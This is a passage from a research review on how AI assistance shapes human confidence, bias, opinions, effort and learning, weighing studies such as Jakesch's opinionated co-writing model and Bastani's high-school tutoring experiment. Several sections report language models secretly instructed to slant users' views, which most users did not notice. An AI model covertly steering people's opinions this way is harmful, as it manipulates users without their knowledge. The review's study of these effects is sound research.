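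Without payment, people with AI scored about as well as someone who copied every suggestion would have. Two of the AI's 18 recorded answers contained a colour that the researchers accepted as correct (a green turtle and a white uniform), so copying them all would give a score of at most about 11%. The unpaid groups scored between 7% and 11%.

Some of the correct answers people gave without AI were probably guesses. The researchers accepted "green" for the turtle and "a car" for Monica's vehicle, which people could write without remembering anything about the films. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) describe how people who are unsure can avoid errors by giving a vaguer answer instead of declining to answer. The AI's suggestions for the vehicle were all specific, such as a Fiat 500, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from people replacing vague but correct answers with specific wrong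 ones.

### What payment changed

With equal rewards and penalties, people should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. Even those without AI answered too often. In Study 2, they got 33% of the questions right and about 46% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 7 cents over six questions. The paid group with AI would have lost about 38 cents, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

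Marcoccia and colleagues predicted before collecting the data that payment would make people decline to answer more often, and that this effect would be weaker among people with AI. They did not find this interaction between payment and AI access in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for instance, payment raised the share of questions declined by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

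The researchers conclude that AI access and payment acted largely independently. This is reasonable in percentage points, although Study 3's result is also compatible with payment having an effect up to 11 points smaller among people with AI. In relative terms, payment had a larger effect among people with AI. It raised their rate of declining to answer more than fourfold, from 1.7% to 7.8%, compared with a rise from 31.7% to 40.7% among people without AI. Because the rate among people with AI started near zero, whether the two effects look independent depends on the scale used.

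Payment also made people rely on the AI less. In Study 2, participants asked for advice on 5.4 of the six questions without payment and on 4.9 with it. In Study 3, the figures were 5.3 and 4.5. In Study 4, everyone saw the advice, but payment doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have rejected some of it. In Studies 3 and 4, payment did not improve the accuracy of people without AI. It did help people who saw wrong suggestions, but they still got fewer questions right than people who saw none.

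### What participants could expect from the AI

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants, like those in Shaw and Nave's experiments, didn't know the advice was wrong. They received no feedback, the researchers never told them which model they were using, and each person saw only one of the three recorded answers to a question, so they couldn't notice that the answers contradicted one another.

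A test in the paper's supplement suggests that they could reasonably expect good advice. In July 2026, the researchers put the six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on Monica's vehicle, but 13 of their 18 replies (72%) match the list of accepted answers. Someone used to chatbots like these would have been about right to report a confidence of 76. People without AI had an average confidence of 30 and were right 28% of the time. Taking the chatbot's answer would therefore have seemed the better choice, even with a penalty for errors.

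Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been right. They infer that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached. However, the experiments did not record initial answers, so some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, and it isn't a failure of judgement to give up a guess when an apparently knowledgeable source disagrees.

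The effect of payment is better evidence that people relied on the AI too much. The advice was equally bad with and without payment, yet paid participants rejected more of it and got more questions right. Some participants could evidently do better than copy the AI, but didn't bother when nothing depended on their answers, as the saved-effort account predicts. Without payment, a wrong answer also had no worse consequences than a blank one, so participants had little reason to decline to answer.

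A fairer test of the claim would tell people how often the AI is right on such questions. If they knew it was right 10% of the time and still stopped saying "I don't know", that would rule out sensible delegation as the explanation. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" just as rarely when the AI is usually right. People probably would, since participants in these experiments had little way to tell how reliable the AI was. Most of their extra answers would then be correct, and the fall in "I don't know" would be an improvement.

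### More confidence or a lower threshold

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, but their data fit the simpler explanation that AI raises people's confidence and leaves the threshold unchanged. Suppose someone answers only when at least 50% sure. They would decline to give the uniform's colour if they were 30% sure without AI, but answer if they were 76% sure with it.

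The two explanations predict different levels of confidence. If only the threshold fell, people would start giving answers they had little faith in, and average confidence in the answers given would drop. In Study 2 it rose steeply. Part of that rise could be an artefact, because people also rated their confidence on questions they declined. But even if people without AI had rated every declined question at zero, their average for the questions they answered would have been only about 36 (29.6 ÷ 0.827), so most of the 46-point gap would remain.

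So higher confidence could explain the missing "I don't know" answers even if the threshold stayed the same, though the threshold may also have fallen. Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure could show whether it did. Participants with and without AI would answer every question and rate their confidence, then choose which answers to withhold. If people without AI withheld answers below 50% confidence and people with AI withheld only those below 30%, the threshold would have fallen. If both groups withheld answers below 50%, the AI would have changed only their confidence. *No Special K!* (2007) analyzes such decisions using signal detection theory instead.

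These two problems may need different remedies. People with inflated confidence need better information about when the AI is wrong. Telling them to answer only when they are sure would achieve little, because they already feel sure, like the students who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia. People with a lowered threshold know they are unsure but answer anyway, so higher penalties for wrong answers or a visible "I don't know" option might be enough.

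An older experiment at the University of Waterloo had the opposite result. Researchers asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions and let half of them use the internet. Those with access were about 5% more likely to say that they didn't know an answer, according to Fortune (2015). One possible reason, according to the university's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*, is that searching lets people confirm an answer or satisfy their curiosity. These participants had to say whether they knew the answer before they looked anything up, so admitting ignorance could help them find out. In the film experiments, people could see the AI's answer first. A chatbot might therefore make people more willing to admit ignorance before they consult it and less willing afterwards.

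### Whether AI users can judge their own performance

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate their score on a whole test rather than their confidence in a single answer. In the first study, 246 participants solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. For each problem, they had to send ChatGPT-4o at least one prompt before giving their own answer. They solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI, but believed they had solved 16.5.

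The second study had 452 participants, its own group without AI, and the promise of a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | Problems solved | Estimate | Overestimate | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 86 | 83 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 78 | 73 |

People with AI again overestimated their score by almost four problems, but so did people without it. The AI raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount. The title of Aalto University's summary of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than the controlled comparison supports.

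People using ChatGPT and people working alone may still have overestimated their scores for different reasons. After the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the problems by itself. It averaged 13.7 when the researchers ran it alone 100 times. Participants therefore overestimated ChatGPT by four problems, about as much as they overestimated themselves. Most described copying problems into the chat and trusting the answers, so their estimates of their own scores may have been largely estimates of ChatGPT's. Someone working alone would have to misjudge their own reasoning to make the same mistake.

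Neither group could tell its right answers from its wrong ones very well. In a random pairing of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without, compared with 50% by chance. Withholding the least confident answers would therefore have removed few errors in either group. With AI, average confidence was above 80% even for wrong answers, so few of them would have fallen below a 50% threshold.

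In both studies, participants who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlations were small (about 0.2), and because participants rated their own understanding, some may have overrated both their understanding and their scores.

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, disappeared when people used AI. In the raw scores, though, the weakest quarter overestimated themselves more than the strongest quarter both with and without AI. Using a statistical model, the researchers attribute this pattern in the AI group to overestimation that everyone shared. In the group without AI, they attribute it partly to weaker performers being worse at judging how they did. One reason for the difference may be that the AI pulled scores closer together, which left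 less variation in skill for people to misjudge.

AI users don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people, divided into one group without AI and four with it, predicted their scores on a six-item final test. All five groups slightly underestimated their scores, by 0.9 items without AI and by 0.5 to 0.7 in the AI groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the size of this error or in how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Together with the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, this makes it doubtful that AI use generally distorts people's estimates of their scores. The 46-point rise in confidence in the film experiments is much larger, but those experiments deliberately paired people with an AI far less accurate than participants had reason to expect.

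People may also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants could use AI on each of four tasks. They used it significantly more often than people's stated preferences had predicted. The gap was larger on easy versions of the tasks, where the researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort.

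## Whether an AI's errors and opinions stay with the user

Suppose the radiologist's software always marks one kind of harmless scar as probably malignant. If she orders a biopsy because of the mark, she has accepted one wrong recommendation. If the hospital then switches the software off and she still orders biopsies for such scars, her own judgement has changed, and she can repeat the error on every similar scan.

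To detect this kind of change, an experimenter has to test people on cases where they see no recommendation, and compare their answers with those of people who never had the AI or with their own earlier answers. The timing of the test also matters, because a change that fades within minutes is much less serious than one that lasts for months.

### Repeating the mistakes of an absent classifier

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of made-up tissue. Each image was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and participants were told that a majority of one colour meant the patient had the disease. Some participants also saw a label from a fictitious AI. The label was right on every image except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light, where it was always wrong. Those images were easy to classify without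 the label, as people working alone misclassified only about 6% of them.

The first experiment, with 169 students, showed only that people accept such labels. The students misclassified, on average, 2.21 of the ten critical images with the AI and 0.69 without it. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 online participants, added a phase without the AI. In the second experiment, one group classified 60 images with the AI and then 25 alone, while a control group worked alone throughout. In the third, everyone classified 40 images with the AI and 40 alone, but half worked alone first. The table shows the percentage of critical images that each group misclassified.

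| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI then alone | 35 (with AI) | 18 (alone) |
| Second experiment, always alone | 6 (alone) | 5 (alone) |
| Third experiment, AI then alone | 37 (with AI) | 33 (alone) |
| Third experiment, alone then AI | 7 (alone) | 37 (with AI) |

Removing the AI roughly halved the errors in the second experiment, but people who had used it still made more than three times as many as the control group. In the third experiment, the error rate barely fell after the AI was removed, to 33%. The fairest comparison is the other group's 7% error rate before it had seen the AI. That group's error rate rose to 37% once the AI's labels appeared, so practice alone didn't protect it.

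Participants varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation for the 33% was 38 percentage points, so some participants must have repeated the AI's mistake on most of the critical images and others on hardly any. In the second experiment, 58% of the AI group had noticed that the AI made mistakes, as had 81% of participants in the third.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The unaided phase included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled and which people could not classify by following the instructions. People who had used the AI put more of these images in the category the AI had wrongly chosen for the critical images. On average, they did so for 2.91 of the five in the second experiment, compared with 2.15 in the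 control group, and for 3.72 compared with 2.65 in the third. Needing time to start looking carefully again wouldn't explain why they favoured that category.

The results are consistent with people adopting the AI's boundary between the two labels. The instructions put the boundary at 50% dark cells, but the AI's labels implied one between 30% and 40%. Someone using that boundary would misclassify the critical images, favor the same label on the evenly split ones, and get nearly everything else right. In the second experiment, the AI also gave one label to 40 of the 60 images when it should have given it to 30, so some people may simply have learned to expect that label more often.

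Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their unaided phase came directly after the AI phase. Their follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), had the same kind of unaided phase and found that warnings reduced the bias people acquired. It also cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

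### How a small bias can grow between people and an AI

People can also pick up a bias that an AI learned from other people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the first task, people saw a group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but fifty people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

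The classifier amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If the faces barely help predict a person's answer, guessing the more common answer will be right most often. When the researchers trained the classifier on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. It did not amplify the bias when they trained it on almost perfectly accurate answers with the same slight bias.

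Another 50 people first judged 150 groups of faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers were now "more sad" 56.3% of the time (d = 0.84, where d is the difference between averages in standard deviations). This share rose from 50.7% in the first 50 groups to 61.4% in the last 50.

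Participants gave these initial answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces, so they couldn't have copied it. But they used the classifier throughout the experiment and had seen its answer for the previous faces moments earlier. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's influence carried over to new cases, but not whether that influence would last after people stopped using the AI.

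The researchers also varied the source of the answers and what they told participants about that source, with 50 people in each group. The table shows the percentage-point increase in "more sad" answers from each group's baseline.

| Source of the answers | Described as an AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

Participants were more influenced by answers they believed came from an AI, whether an AI or people had produced them. But the human answers were much less biased than the AI's, so participants who saw them had less bias to learn. The contrast between 6.4 and 0.9 therefore doesn't compare an AI with an equally biased person.

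In the second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They did this alone for 30 trials and then for 30 trials with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by an average of 25 points, and one made large random errors. Participants again answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. With the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7 (d = 0.28), a shift of less than a tenth of the algorithm's own bias. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 (d = 0.32). Both effects were larger in follow-up groups of 50 people who spent five blocks with a single algorithm (d = 0.72 for the bias and 0.64 for the improvement).

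Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both changed their answers by similar amounts relative to baseline. Apparently, they could tell which algorithm was better but did not notice how much the biased one had affected them.

Only the third task measured people's judgement after they had stopped seeing the AI's output. Participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They made 100 choices before and 100 after viewing a set of images. Fifty people viewed pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of them White men, and another 50 viewed abstract patterns. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the first group and fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%, in the second. The difference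 between these changes was statistically significant (d = 0.46).

This is good evidence that the pictures changed people's choices for at least a few minutes. It doesn't show that the effect is specific to AI, because no group saw equally unrepresentative photographs from a human source.

### Opinions picked up while writing

Writing assistants can influence opinions as well as factual judgements. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others used an editor in which GPT-3 offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue that social media was good for society to one group and bad to another.

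Participants who wrote with an opinionated model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their sentences. They could see the model's suggestions as they wrote, so this alone doesn't show that they changed their minds. A survey they answered afterwards without the assistant is better evidence. In it, 45% of those who had written with the model that favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The model that was critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The difference in what people wrote was more than twice as large (d = 0.5), so judging their opinions from their posts would have overestimated the shift.

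Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have made people feel committed to it. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds. At the end, participants reported what they had thought before writing, and even these answers leaned slightly towards the model's position. Some people may have misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one.

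Most participants did not notice the model's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people straight after a similar writing task, while replaying each session on screen, and analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then judged the suggestion instead of searching their memory for ideas, and built on what it had introduced. Topics raised in suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

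### Biased autocomplete and the failure of warnings

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). One group wrote alone, another received pro-testing suggestions from GPT-3.5, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

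In a survey after the writing task, people who had used the autocomplete were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the control group. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who had accepted none of its words. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group to begin with. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing would have started further from the AI's position, so an initial difference is less likely to explain their shift.

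A suggestion can influence people who reject it by changing what they think about. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) distinguishes recognising a bad suggestion from noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. A scientist could reject every comment an AI makes on a grant proposal and still end up thinking about different questions.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and a better baseline, because the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards its position, while the control group did not shift. Warning some participants about the bias before they started did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others about it immediately after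 writing.

A warning may have failed because people didn't think it applied to the suggestions they saw. About three quarters of participants with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said he uses AI for writing only after he has put down his own thoughts. That would keep an AI from supplying the first idea, but it may not prevent the user's opinions from drifting gradually. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered before they saw each AI response, and their later answers still moved.

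### Learning, persuasion or guessing the purpose of the study

Much of this could be ordinary learning. If people believe an AI is better than they are at reading faces, they should learn from its answers, and Glickman and Sharot accept that such learning may be rational. The accurate algorithm in the dots task improved people's estimates in the same way that the biased one distorted them. Vicente and Matute's results are harder to explain this way, because participants already had a clear rule and could see when a label contradicted it. Even so, some may have assumed the AI had information about the disease that the instructions left out.

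The equivalent explanation for opinions is ordinary persuasion. A suggestion may contain an argument the writer hadn't considered, and changing one's mind after reading a good argument is not a failure of judgement. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this with a third group, who read the arguments as a list. The list had a weaker effect than autocomplete, which suggests that the information alone doesn't explain the whole shift. However, people may skim a list but read a suggestion closely when it appears in the middle of their own sentence, so part of the difference could still be persuasion by arguments they read more carefully.

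Writing a one-sided text might also change opinions by itself. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall. The experiments did not separate these mechanisms. Adding a group that received equally biased suggestions from a human co-author would help show whether any of them depends on AI.

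Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Jakesch and colleagues delayed the main survey question to make this less likely, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues mixed their question with others on unrelated topics. Their warnings about the bias also made the study's purpose easier to guess, so if participants had been trying to please the researchers, the warnings should probably have changed the size of the shift.

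The financial-manager task is more vulnerable to this problem. Participants answered a question about financial managers, saw 300 pictures described as financial managers, and answered the same question again. This sequence hinted at what the researchers expected, and the group that saw abstract patterns didn't get that hint.

### How long the changes last

These experiments establish effects that last for minutes. Jakesch and colleagues' participants finished in about six minutes on average, and the researchers considered the change in opinion "likely transient". Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the writing task, but Dolan reports that they measured only short-term effects afterwards. Glickman and Sharot also don't establish how long the effects last.

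Their dots task offers an indirect hint that the learned bias did not persist in full. For two thirds of the participants, the algorithm with random errors came directly after the biased one. If the bias had fully persisted, it should have clearly shifted the average for that block, but the average did not differ significantly from the baseline. The new algorithm's estimates were too high about as often as too low, so they may have corrected the bias rather than just given it time to fade.

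A short-lived effect can still matter if people use the same AI every day. The radiologist's threshold for calling a shadow suspicious might return to normal over a weekend and shift again on Monday morning. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to test people without the AI after a delay, and again after months of regular use. Requarth writes that no one has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to look for unnoticed shifts in their thinking.

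*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study outside the laboratory, looked for AI errors in the community forecasts on the site Metaculus and found no clear sign of them. It used 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Between the two periods, the community's forecasts moved slightly towards the answers that three language models later gave to the same questions. But both could have been approaching the truth as new information arrived. After Spiro accounted for that, if the models' average was 10 points above the community's earlier forecast, the community's forecast rose by an estimated extra 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

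The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. The second measurement used the first forecast after 1 February 2023, only two months after ChatGPT's launch. The AI answers came from later models that nobody could have consulted then. Spiro also found that the three models' errors were strongly correlated (0.77 on average), so someone who checks one chatbot's forecast against another's may find the same mistake in both and become more confident in it.

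## Engagement: effort, persistence and unaided ability

Engagement is the effort a person puts into a task. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they look at how long people work, what information they search for, what questions they ask and whether they keep going when a problem gets hard. Measured by time, a radiologist who spends five seconds instead of a minute on a scan marked by AI is less engaged, though she may be saving time for a harder scan.

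AI could reduce engagement and ability in three ways. People may put in less effort while the AI is available. They may give up sooner on later problems without it. They may also lose a skill or never acquire it. Less effort with the AI doesn't imply either of the last two effects, since someone who splits a restaurant bill with a calculator may still be able to divide by hand. Researchers need an unaided test to detect the last two, and a low score could mean either that people couldn't solve the problems or that they didn't try.

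### Less effort while the AI is available

The largest study of effort, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to manipulate a plot on the screen. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

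In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In unsupervised placement tests, response times for word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. These times didn't change in supervised tests, so students hadn't simply become faster at word problems.

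The records don't show who used AI, and very different habits could produce the same average. Rismanchian and colleagues averaged the logarithm of time, which gives very fast answers a lot of weight. If students pasted about 14% of word problems into a chatbot and finished those ten times as fast, the average would fall by about 27% even if they worked on the rest exactly as before.

Adults also report putting in less effort when they use AI at work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), frequent users of generative AI reported less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". These answers depend on people's ability to judge how hard they would have worked without AI. The survey also can't show that AI use caused the difference, because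 people with more routine work may both use AI more and need to think less. Even if accurate, the reports don't measure what people can still do without AI.

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, looked for signs of effort in brain activity, which they recorded with scalp electrodes while 54 people wrote essays. Over three sessions, participants used a chatbot, a search engine or no tools. The Decoder reports that they were mostly college students and had 20 minutes per essay. The chatbot group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Former chatbot users who now wrote without tools had reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers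 interpreted as under-engagement.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna*, estimate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also object that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings. Lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy or shifts in attention instead of less engagement. The fourth session reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity may have affected the results. The search-engine group quoted its essays about as well as the group without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that any outside help creates a "cognitive debt".

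People who copy text from a chatbot will find it hard to quote, so that result suggests they worked less on those essays, not that they became worse writers. Only the fourth session bears on lasting effects, and it is too small to establish one. Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term.

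### Giving up sooner once the AI has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 online participants, that tested what people do after losing access to AI.

In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12 problems, 191 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared for the last three problems. Participants knew the AI would be unavailable for some problems but got no warning when it was removed. The other 163 worked alone throughout. Everyone could skip a problem by pressing a button, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

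The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and a better design. The third had 201 people, who answered five reading-comprehension questions with or without AI and then three more alone. The table shows the percentages of the three final problems that people solved and skipped. Skipped problems also count as unsolved.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI, control) | Solved after AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after AI | Skipped by controls |
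|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 185, 120 | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Second, fractions | 308, 277 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Third, reading | 85, 83 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because the researchers excluded far more controls than people with AI. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they removed anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 controls (26%) and 6 of the 191 people with AI (3%).

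If weak participants were equally common in both groups, about 44 of them stayed in the AI group's results. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 75%, and the exclusions would explain the entire gap. If they solved one problem in five, the rest would have averaged about 69%, and the exclusions would leave 5 points of the gap unexplained.

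Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second experiment by excluding people based on three easy problems that everyone attempted alone at the start. This removed similar shares of both groups (11.7% and 12.9%). The control group also had a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen, which disappeared at the same point as the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points but remained statistically significant. Over three problems, that is about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.24).

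The reading experiment is better evidence that people gave up sooner, and its difference in skipping was significant. But few questions were skipped, about 20 by the 85 people who had used AI and two or three by the 83 controls. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

Giving up doesn't explain all of the lower scores. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, while the controls solved about 83%. In the reading experiment, the figures were about 83% and 90%.

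Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. Getting answers in seconds may make ordinary work feel slow, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the control group had more practice. They had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves, and in both fraction experiments one of the three final problems was identical to a problem they had already worked through. People who had copied the AI's answers missed that practice. A group given an ordinary answer key would have shown whether the effect is specific to AI.

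The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The test problems were also the same kind that people had just done with the AI, so the results don't show that people became less persistent in general.

### Asking for answers or asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The table compares them with the controls. Its last column shows the change from the easy problems at the start to the harder ones at the end.

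| Main use of the AI | People | Solved (%) | Skipped (%) | Change in share solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65 | 13 | −11 |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76 | 5 | +5 |
| None | 37 | 89 | 7 | +11 |
| Control group | 277 | 77 | 7 | +1 |

The harm appears only among people who asked the AI for answers, but they chose to use it that way, and people who make that choice may differ from the rest. Such differences can be large. The 37 people who had the AI but didn't use it solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems than the controls, who never had it. Since neither used AI, those 37 people were probably more able or more motivated. The groups didn't differ significantly on the problems at the start, but three easy problems can't measure ability very precisely.

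The randomised comparison allows a rough correction. If access to the AI made no difference to people who used it for hints or not at all, the whole 6-point loss came from the 189 who asked for answers. Their loss would be about 10 points (6 × 308 ÷ 189), slightly less than the 12-point gap between them and the controls. This is consistent with harm from asking for answers, but the estimate depends on hints having no effect. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to an AI that gives only answers or one that gives only hints.

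### Skills that people never acquire

A school experiment by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, came close to that comparison. It involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

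The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was told to give hints instead of the answer and was given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The table gives average scores out of 100, estimated by adding each tutor's effect to the average for the group without AI.

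| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on the unaided exam by 17%, or 5.4 points out of 100. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem with GPT Base was that students used it as a "crutch" that spared them from working through the material. It could also have taught them wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the 57 practice problems. But students' losses on the exam were not significantly larger on topics where it made more logical errors, and there was only weak evidence of such a pattern for arithmetic errors. If students' reliance on GPT Base was the main problem, a more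 accurate chatbot wouldn't solve it, and could make copying more attractive. Because GPT Tutor combined hints with correct solutions, the experiment can't show which of these safeguards protected students.

The students misjudged these effects. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Self-reports about AI, like those in the survey of knowledge workers, may therefore not reflect changes in people's abilities.

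AI help can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants, in which learning gains were 17% with mathematics help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% without help. The help was part of a tutoring system, so participants couldn't ask a chatbot for whatever they wanted.

Bastani and colleagues gave their exam straight after practice, so it measured what students had learned in that session, not what they remembered later. Rismanchian and colleagues provide some evidence on retention, from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously answered 70% of the word problems correctly, they would now answer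 about 64% correctly. The confidence interval runs from about 57% to just under 70%, so the decline could be substantial or negligible. In unsupervised tests, these odds rose by 85%, as they would if many students were using AI. This contrast makes AI a likely cause of the decline, but the study didn't follow individual students to see whether those who used AI forgot the material.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts, on reading code and on finding errors in it.

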